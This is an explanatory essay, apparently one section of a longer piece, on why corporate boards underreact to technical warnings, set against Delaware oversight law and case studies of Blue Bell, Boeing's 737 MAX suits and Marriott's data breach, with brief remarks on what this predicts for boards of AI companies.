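# Why corporate boards underreact to new technological threats, and what that predicts for AI risk

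## What boards do and why technical warnings may fail to move them

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to direct it. The board chooses the chief executive, sets that person's pay, approves the largest transactions and oversees the rest of the business. Most directors work elsewhere or have retired. In recent years shareholders have sued several boards for doing too little about technical dangers, including the flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX, the security of Marriott's guest records and the handling of user data at Facebook. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also have boards, and some of the warnings they receive concern harm well beyond the company. Knowing how boards in general respond to warnings should help predict how these boards will respond.

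A board underreacts when it does less about a warning than the information available at the time justified, not merely less than people later wish it had done. This definition is hard to apply because nearly every well-known case is known through a disaster.

### How directors and managers divide the work

Most boards of listed American companies have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. A full board typically meets six to ten times a year, usually for a day or less, and its committees meet in between. Executives and their staff write the papers that directors receive before each meeting, the company secretary compiles them, and the chair, who at many American companies is also the chief executive, sets the agenda. Outside directors can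 ask for more information and hire their own advisers, but they have to know what to ask for.

Directors oversee how executives manage risk. Lipton, Cain and colleagues write in *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a guide from a law firm that advises boards, that directors cannot and should not take part in day-to-day risk management. The New York Stock Exchange's rules similarly leave the assessment of risk to the chief executive and senior management, and require the audit committee, which mainly oversees the accounts, to discuss the policies that govern this work. A company may assign risk to another committee, and federal law requires large banks to have a risk committee with at least one risk management expert. At other companies, the audit committee often handles technical dangers by default.

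Minutes give a rare view of board meetings. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), by Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, examines the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. About two-thirds of the issues were supervisory. For 99% of the issues, the directors had only one option to consider, and they disagreed with the chief executive about 3% of the time. Minutes tend to omit arguments settled before the meeting, and state-linked companies in one country may not be typical. Still, directors who see only one option have little chance to discover that a danger called for a different one.

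### The oversight duty

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so that state's judges have written much of the law on directors' duties. In 1963 its Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a system of "espionage" on their employees. Chancellor William Allen read that holding narrowly in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Prosecutors had charged Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, with paying doctors for patient referrals. In August 1994, the day after the first indictment, shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Caremark later pleaded guilty to one felony, mail fraud, and paid governments and insurers about $250 million.

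Allen only had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, and he thought the claims extremely weak. Experts had told the directors that the contracts with doctors were lawful, though contestable, and the company had kept tightening its rules. But he added that directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely information about its performance and legal compliance. He left the system's level of detail to their judgment. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or Caremark duty.

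Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty and set out its elements in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach it by utterly failing to put any reporting system or controls in place, or by having a system and consciously failing to monitor what it shows. In practice, the second kind of breach usually means ignoring red flags, which are warnings that reached the directors and signalled serious wrongdoing or danger. In either case, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and gross carelessness is not enough.

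The bar is this high partly because of how Delaware classifies directors' duties. A company's charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large companies' charters do, but it cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. The court treated a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty, so directors can still be personally liable for damages, but only for conduct that few plaintiffs can prove. Allen had already defended a demanding test by arguing that qualified people would otherwise refuse to serve.

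*Stone* also shows how serious a failure can be without making directors liable under the test. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, some of them connected with a fraud on more than forty investors. Federal regulators had concluded that the board did not adequately oversee the bank's anti-money-laundering programme. The Delaware Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of the suit. A consultant had described a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the programme each quarter, so a system existed, and the plaintiffs conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. Justice Holland warned against equating "a bad outcome with bad faith". The ruling is sensible as a rule about personal liability, but it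 is little help in judging whether a board is good at hearing about danger, since the system at AmSouth satisfied the court and did not bring the problem to the board.

A different protection, the business judgment rule, covers the decisions that directors actually make. Courts ask whether the directors followed a rational process in good faith, not whether the decision was wise. Even an "egregious" decision, Allen wrote, gives no ground for liability if the process was sound. Directors who hear a technical warning, discuss it for twenty minutes and decide to do nothing are therefore in a safer legal position than directors who never put the subject on an agenda. The rule does not protect directors who knowingly let the company break positive law (binding statutes, regulations and orders). But courts mostly leave business risk, the chance of loss from lawful activity, to the board, and this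 distinction proved decisive in suits over data breaches.

Most oversight suits end before trial, partly because of the bad-faith test and partly for procedural reasons. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder must either ask the directors to sue or show that asking would be futile because too many of them could not judge the request impartially. Shareholders usually argue that the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, which again depends on bad faith. They must also plead specific facts before discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and testimony. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* attributes the low success rate mainly to these two requirements, but notes that judges have become more receptive in recent years. Even so, the first trial of such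 a claim, against Facebook's parent Meta, did not begin until July 2025, 29 years after *Caremark*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), a settlement ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify.

### Blue Bell and the meaning of "no system"

The clearest example of a board without a reporting system is that of Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. Surfaces at its Oklahoma plant tested positive for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, according to a federal inspection reported in *Blue Bell Creameries Knew About Listeria Contamination in 2013* (Lupkin, 2015). In February 2015, Texas officials told the company that two of its products had tested positive. Blue Bell had its drivers remove the remaining stock from shelves but issued no recall and did not tell customers, according to the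 Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered to Pay $17.25 Million in Criminal Penalties*. The outbreak put ten people in hospital, three of whom died. The company then recalled all its products, shut all its plants and, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, laid off over a third of its workforce.

A shareholder sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* explains that the plaintiff obtained the evidence from Blue Bell's own files through a shareholder's statutory right to inspect a company's books and records. The gaps in board oversight mattered most. Managers had received the bad test results, but the minutes recorded no board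 discussion of them, according to Atkins and Lockwood (2019) in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The board had no committee for food safety, no procedure requiring managers to report on it to the directors, and no regular date for considering it.

Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that its managers ran a safety programme. The court did not accept this as a substitute for board oversight. Managers can comply with regulations without giving directors a way to learn that something has gone wrong. Chief Justice Leo Strine allowed boards wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system and insisted only that directors try to put one in place, which he called a "bottom-line requirement".

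*Marchand* also popularized the idea of mission-critical risk, a risk so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. For a company that sells only ice cream, unsafe ice cream is such a risk. The argument extends readily to a company that sells only access to AI models, but Strine was writing about compliance in a densely regulated industry, and much of what people fear from AI models breaks no specific rule. The precedent has other limits. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses how unusual the facts were. At that stage, the court also had to accept the plaintiff's allegations as true, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

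### Six candidate causes

The law sets out how directors can avoid liability, but it does not explain why capable people with reputations to lose would fail to act on a real danger. Research on boards and decision-making suggests at least six reasons: filtered information, scarce expertise, crowded agendas, skewed incentives, the lack of a precedent or a measurable base rate, and deference to the chief executive. These can operate together, but they call for different remedies.

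Blue Bell's directors never saw the listeria results. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), formally model why executives might withhold information. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors them. A chief executive who shares what they know gets better advice but also closer scrutiny, and the more independent the board, the more the chief executive stands to lose from that scrutiny. So the independence that reformers value can reduce the information a board receives. AI systems can also filter what reaches the board. Pierluigi Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies increasingly use them to detect anomalies and sort internal complaints, so a model's blind spots help determine which warnings directors see. If filtering is the main reason boards underreact, they should act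 once the facts reach them.

Directors may not act on a technical warning if they cannot tell what the facts mean. Allen cited an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who said that directors are general advisers and not specialists, and recruitment still follows that pattern. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), an annual count by an executive search firm, found that 37% of the year's new independent directors were current or former chief executives and another 27% came from finance. Some of those chief executives will have run technology companies, so the figures somewhat understate technical knowledge. Turnover is also slow. Spencer Stuart counted 0.7 new directors per board in 2026, so a board that wants a new kind of expertise may wait more than a year for a seat to open.

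Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), studied American companies that new rules had pushed to add outside directors. Performance improved where information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened where it was hard to acquire. Companies at the edge of a technology are among the hardest to understand, and directors describe this difficulty in interviews about cybersecurity. But expertise does not guarantee caution. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson, in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis and did worse during it.

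Even directors who would understand a technical warning have little time to consider it. A board that meets eight times a year for six hours has 48 hours to cover accounts, strategy, pay, succession, acquisitions and every danger the company faces. The guide by Lipton and colleagues opens with a list of current risks that includes monetary policy, labour shortages, severe weather, biodiversity loss and generative AI. Many directors also sit on other boards. Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), classed a board as busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. They found that companies with busy boards were less profitable, and that these boards were less likely to remove a chief executive after poor results. These findings concern divided attention in general and do not show that technical warnings go unread.

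All three of these explanations assume that a fully informed board would want to act, but its incentives may lead it not to. Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showed that a party whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause will take too little care. Limited liability puts shareholders in this position by capping their loss at the value of their shares.

Suppose a firm worth 100 faces a 1% chance of causing harm of 20,000. Society's expected loss is 1% of 20,000, or 200. Shareholders can lose only the firm, so their expected loss is 1% of 100, or 1. A safeguard that costs 5 and removes the risk entirely would therefore leave society 195 better off but shareholders 4 worse off. In general, if *p* is the chance of the harm, *H* its size and *V* the value of the firm, such a safeguard is worth buying for society when it costs less than *p* × *H*, but for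 shareholders only when it costs less than *p* times the smaller of *H* and *V*. Once the harm exceeds the value of the firm, any further increase in harm leaves the shareholders' expected loss unchanged. In this example, shareholders would gain from the safeguard only if the chance of harm exceeded 5% or the firm were worth more than 500.

Real directors consider their consciences and reputations as well as shareholders' returns. Regulators can also force the purchase, and an investor who owns shares across the whole economy bears some of the harm through other holdings. But the example shows that a board can underreact by society's measure without anyone being ignorant or lazy. Better reports would not change the result, and a board that declined the safeguard after proper discussion would breach no oversight duty unless a statute or regulation required the safeguard.

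The example supplied a 1% probability, but for a new technology nobody can look up the rate. Directors then fall back on experience, which misleads about rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues had people choose between gambles. Some read a description of the odds, while others learned them by drawing sample outcomes. The second group gave rare outcomes less weight than their probability deserved, partly because many had drawn too few samples to see one. Similarly, if a company's yearly chance of disaster is 1% and the years are independent, it has about an 82% chance of twenty quiet years in a row. Those years will feel like proof of safety to the people who lived through them, though they are only weak evidence.

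Even if a warning overcomes every other obstacle, directors may still dismiss it out of deference to the chief executive. Randall Morck, in *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance* (2008), compared directors with the subjects of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a man in charge told them to. Obedience fell in versions of the experiment where peers objected or the authority left the room, and Morck uses this to argue for independent chairs and for meetings without the chief executive. The analogy is suggestive, but a boardroom differs from a laboratory, partly because directors can take advice.

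Blue Bell shows how loyalty can form in more ordinary ways. One supposedly independent director had spent 28 years at the company and had risen to chief financial officer with the help of the founding Kruse family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 for a local college, which named a building after him. He had once supported removing the chief executive, a Kruse, as chair, which the lower court counted as a sign of independence. Atkins and Lockwood report that the Supreme Court still doubted he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. People generally seem able to vote against a friend on a question of board structure and still be slow to believe that the friend is running a dangerous plant.

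### The case that inaction was reasonable

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour is that the directors were right to act as they did. Companies generate warnings all the time, and most come to nothing. Acting on all of them would be ruinous, and the one that mattered stands out only in hindsight.

The psychology behind this argument is solid. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew an outcome judged it to have been more likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, an effect called hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), tested this bias on a legal question close to the one about boards, asking participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those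 who judged before any flood thought the risk too small to justify the expense, but most of those who judged the same choice after a flood called the city negligent. Instructions designed to correct the bias made no significant difference.

The criticism of Blue Bell's directors survives this objection fairly well, because one can think that an ice cream maker's directors should ask about contamination without knowing about the deaths. AmSouth's directors are harder to fault. For cases between these two, the most useful evidence is what people wrote down before the outcome: board papers, engineers' memos, minutes, and the dates on which each reached a director. A board that had good reason to discount a warning should have left some sign of it in the record, such as a question to the engineers or an estimate of the odds. If the minutes show no such sign, that suggests the board had no good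 reason, but only weakly, because lawyers often keep minutes short on purpose.

How reasonable it was to ignore a warning also depends on how often similar warnings proved false. If engineers had raised two hundred equally serious warnings and only one came true, a director who ignored that one had good reason to expect it to be false. But even a 1 in 200 chance of the harm of 20,000 in the example above carries an expected loss of 100, twenty times the price of the safeguard. The cost of the cheapest useful response matters too. A board may be prudent not to ground a fleet or halt a product on thin evidence, but it seldom has good reason not to commission an independent test. Inaction also looks worse if insurers, regulators or rival companies with the same information had already acted.

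Lawsuits and inquiries cannot show how often boards rightly ignore a warning, because they select the warnings that came true. Measuring that would require researchers to sample warnings before anyone knew the result. AI offers an unusual opportunity to do this because the worst harms that researchers forecast from it have not happened. Anyone who judges an AI company's board today has to rely on roughly the same information as its directors.

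## Boeing: two crashes, a new safety committee and a second lawsuit

Shareholders have twice sued Boeing's directors for failing in their oversight duty, both times before the same judge. The first suit followed two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The board had hardly any system for hearing about aircraft safety at the time, and the suit recovered $237.5 million for Boeing. The second suit followed the loss of a panel from another 737 MAX in flight. By then the board had an elaborate system for hearing about safety, and the suit ended at the pleading stage.

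### The flight-control software

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed and needed readings from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabilizer about four times as far, and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly.

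Some people at Boeing had seen signs of the danger. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, in 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing later admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides what training pilots need, by concealing that MCAS had been extended to operate at low speeds. The FAA's training requirements therefore left MCAS out, and most pilots had never heard of it.

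### What the directors heard

According to the shareholders' complaint, none of these concerns reached the board before the first crash. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and all 189 people aboard died. Within about two weeks, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from airlines and pilots. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe and disputed the press reports. The board first discussed the crash together on 23 November, on an optional call. In February 2019 it decided to delay any internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

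FAA analysts calculated in December 2018 that the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after most other countries' regulators had done so. Boeing's board took the chairmanship from Muilenburg that October and removed him as chief executive in December.

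The FAA's conduct is the best defence of the directors, since a specialist regulator that had an alarming forecast also kept the aircraft in service. But the directors could have started an internal investigation, which would have cost very little compared with grounding the fleet. They postponed it when they already knew that 189 people had died and that a newspaper had linked the crash to undisclosed software. That delay looks like underreaction even if we set aside the second crash. Filtered information helps explain the board's ignorance before the Lion Air crash, but deference to the chief executive better explains its delay between the crashes.

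### The 2021 ruling

Pension funds from New York and Colorado sued on Boeing's behalf. On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let their main claim proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found the funds had adequately alleged that the directors set up no safety oversight before the Lion Air crash and ignored red flags between the two crashes.

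Zurn followed *Marchand*, the Blue Bell case, on the lack of oversight and found similar gaps. No Boeing committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. The full board had no schedule for considering it, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers sent reports when they chose to, mostly with favourable or strategic news. Employees had complained about safety inside the company, but Boeing had no channel for passing their complaints to the board. Boeing's lawyers argued that company documents showed real oversight. Zurn disagreed, and she did not accept compliance with FAA rules as a substitute for board oversight.

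She inferred bad faith partly from these gaps and partly from the directors' own words. David Calhoun, then the lead independent director, had told reporters in 2019 that the board met very soon after the Lion Air crash, but board records obtained by the shareholders showed that it had not. After the second crash another director, Arthur Collins, suggested by email that the board devote a meeting to quality, citing his experience as head of Medtronic, a medical device maker. The directors seemed to know what they should have been doing, because one had publicly described oversight that had not happened and another had privately recognized the need for it.

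Zurn also treated the Lion Air crash as a red flag. According to the allegations, the directors handled it as a publicity and legal problem and did not ask whether the aircraft was safe to fly. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. As in *Marchand*, the ruling assessed only the shareholders' allegations and did not establish that the directors had done anything wrong.

### Who paid, and for what

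The parties filed a settlement two months later. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and OPB's *Boeing Settles With Funds That Sued After 737 Max Crashes* (2021) reported that neither the directors nor Boeing would have to pay anything. The payment was the largest recovery from an oversight suit in Delaware's history, but it equaled about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crisis had cost the company, and $18.26 million of it went to the shareholders' lawyers.

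*Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery's transcript of the approval hearing, shows why the insurers paid rather than the directors. The directors and officers had $550 million of insurance, far more than their personal wealth, and Boeing could draw on $280 million of it. Joel Friedlander, who represented the funds, said the insurers' money would not have been available in a deal that also made directors pay. The board could also have appointed a special committee to take over the suit, and legal costs during the delay would have reduced the insurance left for a settlement.

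Two shareholders objected to the settlement. A lawyer for one pointed out that Muilenburg had left with $62 million and argued that even $1 million from him would have sent a signal. Zurn called the desire for contrition understandable but approved the deal. She reasoned that a victory at trial might have brought a finding of liability but would not have reformed the board.

Friedlander thought it would have been "very difficult" to prove the directors liable for the lack of a system that could have kept the defective aircraft off the market. The stronger claim concerned the months between the crashes, when a more active board might have grounded the fleet and prevented the second crash. Even a diligent board may struggle to catch a design flaw, but the first crash was a much plainer warning.

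In the settlement, Boeing agreed to keep at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive in its bylaws, and to appoint an ombudsperson with whom employees could raise concerns confidentially. It also agreed to keep considering safety measures when setting executive pay. The ombudsperson programme had to last five years and the other reforms at least four. If those terms ran from the final judgment in March 2022, most expired in March 2026.

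### The reporting system that Boeing built

The board began reforms well before the settlement. It set up a temporary committee on aircraft policies in April 2019 and the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and over $2 billion in compensation to resolve a charge over its dealings with the FAA. In that agreement, the Department of Justice credited Boeing with creating the committee, centralizing its safety staff and having all engineers report through the chief engineer. The later settlement limited the committee to independent directors and specified what managers had to report to it.

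The fullest account of this system is *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* by Zurn (2026), the judge who later dismissed the second suit. The board met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety each time. The chief aerospace safety officer briefed it twice a year. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and its members had extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety.

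The committee received four kinds of report. A risk register gave measurements and planned remedies for known hazards. Incident reports described problems with aircraft in service and their likely causes, and were meant to reach directors within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The third kind covered Speak Up, the channel for employees' safety concerns, and the fourth covered matters that needed special attention, such as rework (the repair of earlier defects). The audit committee separately received a yearly report on compliance risks. This reporting was a very large change from 2018, when the board heard about safety only if managers chose to raise it.

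### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX lost its left door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, at 15,000 feet after taking off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The fuselage, made by Spirit AeroSystems, had arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets. To replace the rivets, workers removed four bolts and opened the plug, and nobody put the bolts back. None of these workers had experience with door plugs. They made no record of the removal, and no inspector checked the plug after it was closed.

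The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Its audit of Boeing and Spirit found 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing and other requirements. The National Transportation Safety Board found "systemic nonconformance issues". Federal prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but the judge who rejected the resulting plea deal thought it was unclear how Boeing had done so.

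Three pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Before the ruling, *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the case as a chance to expand directors' liability, because the new failure followed earlier misconduct and promised reforms. The funds had to rely on board papers they had obtained as shareholders. Zurn had refused to let them gather more evidence before their complaint survived a motion to dismiss, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

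The funds drew on those papers in their complaint, which devoted 95 pages to three years of reports and presentations that they called red flags. They also alleged that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully.

### Why the second suit failed

Zurn dismissed the whole case on 13 August 2026. She wrote that a red flag must make the need to act so obvious that directors who ignore it are knowingly neglecting their duty. It must also concern misconduct similar to what later harmed the company. She found that the warnings in this case were at most yellow flags.

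Many of the warnings concerned business risk, which courts leave to directors. The board knew that Boeing had laid off experienced workers during the pandemic and hired novices, that Spirit was supplying faulty parts, and that delays forced employees to do some jobs out of order. Other warnings concerned debris left in aircraft, poor control of tools, unapproved parts and alleged retaliation against staff who did safety work on the FAA's behalf. The funds had not shown that any of these problems contributed to the blowout.

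The warning most closely related to the accident was about removal records, which workers should have created when they took out the bolts. Directors learned from the compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and taken formal action against it. Prosecutors later wrote that numerous FAA actions since 2019 had concerned the company's policy on removals. But the funds could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about, so Zurn gave the reports little weight. Her reasoning about bad faith is sound, but the episode is discouraging for safety. Experienced directors knew that their regulator had opened investigations, and nothing in the opinion shows that they asked what the investigations were about.

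The reports were more specific about "stamping", by which employees certify that they have completed a required step. Managers told the board in 2023 that stamping violations had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn cited the training, new tools and analysis of causes described in the same papers, and concluded that managers were working on a continuing risk and had not signalled that the board needed to step in. Under this approach, managers' description of a remedy can protect directors even when the remedy has not yet worked.

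Zurn rejected the claim about production targets because Boeing had adjusted them. In December 2022, managers rated staffing, quality, suppliers and factory health as risks, some at the most serious level, and postponed the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. Zurn treated such delays as evidence that the board acted in good faith, though the presentation she cited described this delay as management's decision.

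The two rulings applied the same test to very different records:

| Point | 2021 ruling | 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
| Safety committee before the first event | None | Permanent and independent |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular discussion | Every meeting |
| Reports from managers | Occasional and mostly favourable | Regular, with problems and planned remedies |
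| Main alleged warning | A fatal crash of the same model | Dozens of reports on manufacturing risks |
| Response to the warning | Board postponed an investigation | Managers described repairs, training and new controls |
| Evidence of bad faith | Missing structures, public claims and emails | None that the court accepted |
| Result | Claim against directors survived, then settled | All claims dismissed |

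Board papers helped the shareholders in the first case because they contained so little about safety, but in the second they contained so much that they helped the directors instead. Zurn worried that the funds' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". This is a serious concern, because boards would ask for fewer reports if each one increased their liability. But Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and heavy reporting creates the same problem for a director trying to find the one urgent item in a thick set of papers.

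### Safer aircraft or safer directors?

The best evidence that the new structure improved safety is how quickly directors acted after the blowout. The safety committee met within a day and twice more within a week, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the Renton factory, which took place on 18 January. After the Lion Air crash, the board had taken 25 days to hold an optional call. The FAA's grounding and production cap would have forced some response in 2024 whatever the committee did, but regulators had also been investigating in 2018. The board had also acted before the blowout, authorizing $100 million in October 2023 to support Spirit after managers had reported the company's defects for months. It approved a merger with Spirit in June 2024.

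There is much less evidence that work on the factory floor improved before January 2024. Stamping violations had not fallen, and managers reported in June 2023 that rework had risen by 2.4% since 2022. In December 2023, a month before the blowout, the committee learned that employees were submitting fewer safety concerns through Speak Up than in the previous year. That could mean fewer problems or less willingness to report them. The complaint also described employees who said they had faced retaliation, but it did not allege that the board knew of their accounts, so some information may still not have been reaching the board.

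The shareholders' lawyers chose these figures to make the board look bad, and nobody can observe how the factory would have performed under the old system with the same new workforce and struggling supplier. Fatal crashes are too rare for a few years of data to show which system is safer.

The argument that the structure mainly protects directors draws on lawyers' advice to their clients. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) reported that the law firm advised boards to document their oversight in a form they could give to shareholders, and suggested that this was "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes" than the monitoring itself. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) treated the second ruling as a guide for boards, and recommended clear responsibility for mission-critical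 risks, procedures for reporting problems upward and records made at the time. Ervine's *Duty of Oversight* (2026) added that good records may persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue.

This advice does not show that Boeing's directors cared mainly about liability, because law firms sell protection from lawsuits, and a report written for a court can also inform a director. Delaware's judges deliberately offer that protection to encourage boards to monitor. The structure made Boeing's directors harder to sue and probably made them faster to respond to an accident. It is doubtful that it made the aircraft safer before the blowout, because the most relevant measures in the record were flat or getting worse. Stronger evidence that the committee improved safety would be a case where it overruled a manager who rated a risk as moderate, or held back a production increase that managers wanted. Zurn's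 opinion contains no example of either, though she did not need one to dismiss the case.

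## Marriott, SolarWinds and Meta: data failures in court

Aircraft makers answer to a specialist regulator and follow detailed safety rules, but most American companies that hold other people's data face no comparable rules for protecting it. This difference strongly affected the outcomes when shareholders sued over data failures. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Marriott's directors in 2021 and another against SolarWinds's directors in 2022, both at the same early stage, even though Marriott's board heard about security regularly and SolarWinds's board hardly at all. A third suit, against the directors of Facebook's parent Meta, reached trial in 2025 and ended in a $190 million settlement. Meta's directors were more exposed to liability because a federal regulator had already put the company under a binding privacy order.

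### Marriott: the risk that the board had ranked first

Marriott bought Starwood, a rival hotel group, for $13 billion in September 2016, largely to acquire its loyalty programme. Hackers were already inside Starwood's network. In a complaint against Marriott, the Alaska Department of Law (2024) said the hackers broke in around 28 July 2014, stole administrators' credentials and used them to move around the network for four years.

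Marriott's directors ranked cybersecurity as the greatest risk facing the company in 2016, but ordered no specific review of Starwood's security before buying it, according to *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Arne M. Sorenson* by Will (2021), the judge who dismissed the suit. Five days after the companies signed the deal, Starwood disclosed malware in the payment systems of 54 hotels. An internal Marriott report later noted that Starwood's systems lacked some encryption and tokenization, which replaces sensitive data such as card numbers with substitute codes. Neither the malware disclosure nor the report's findings reached Marriott's board before the deal closed.

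Directors were better informed afterwards. On 8 February 2017 the audit committee learned that internal auditors had rated Marriott's cybersecurity "Needs Improvement" and that the company's plan for responding to attacks was out of date. Two days later Bruce Hoffmeister, the chief information officer, told the full board that Starwood's standards did not require tokenization, point-to-point encryption or compliance with the card industry's security rules. PwC, a consulting firm, had made four main recommendations, and Hoffmeister said work on tokenization would begin immediately.

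The full board received its next cybersecurity update a year later. In February 2018 the finance chief reported that Marriott was moving Starwood's systems to its own standards and expected to finish in September 2019. That August, Hoffmeister described four incidents involving old Starwood systems, including malware on a server that Marriott's legal department used.

On 7 September 2018 an alert showed that an unknown user had queried Starwood's reservation database. Investigators found malware on 17 September, and the chief executive, Arne Sorenson, told the board the next day. On 19 November Marriott discovered that the intruders' files contained guests' personal information, and it announced the breach eleven days later. It first estimated that the breach had exposed data on up to 500 million guests, including passport numbers and payment details, and later lowered the figure to under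 383 million.

A pension fund for St. Louis firefighters sued, but its claim about the missing security review came too late. Delaware allows about three years for such claims, and the fund filed in December 2019, more than three years after the purchase, having spent nearly eleven months seeking board papers. Vice Chancellor Lori Will therefore never decided whether the directors should have ordered a review. Even a timely claim would probably have failed, since skipping a review looks more like carelessness than bad faith, and Marriott's charter protected its directors from paying damages for carelessness. But before the purchase, Marriott could still have changed the price or withdrawn, and its directors had just named cybersecurity as the company's greatest risk.

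The fund also argued that the directors had ignored red flags after the purchase. Will answered that the board had received security reports and had been told about the weaknesses and that managers were fixing them. She conceded that the work was "probably too slow" in hindsight, but a failed attempt at a remedy is not bad faith. Finally, the fund complained that Marriott took 83 days to tell its guests about the breach. Will noted that the notification laws the parties had discussed concerned personal data, and that nothing showed the directors knew before November that hackers had accessed any.

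The strongest criticism of the directors, given what they knew, concerns the year after February 2017. They had learned that a network full of guests' records lacked basic protections, and searching it for intruders would have cost little compared with the $13 billion purchase. Will's opinion does not show that any director asked for such a search. In their defence, nobody had told them of an intrusion, outside consultants were at work, and managers had given them a plan. This was at most a mild underreaction, much less serious than the Boeing board's delay after the first crash.

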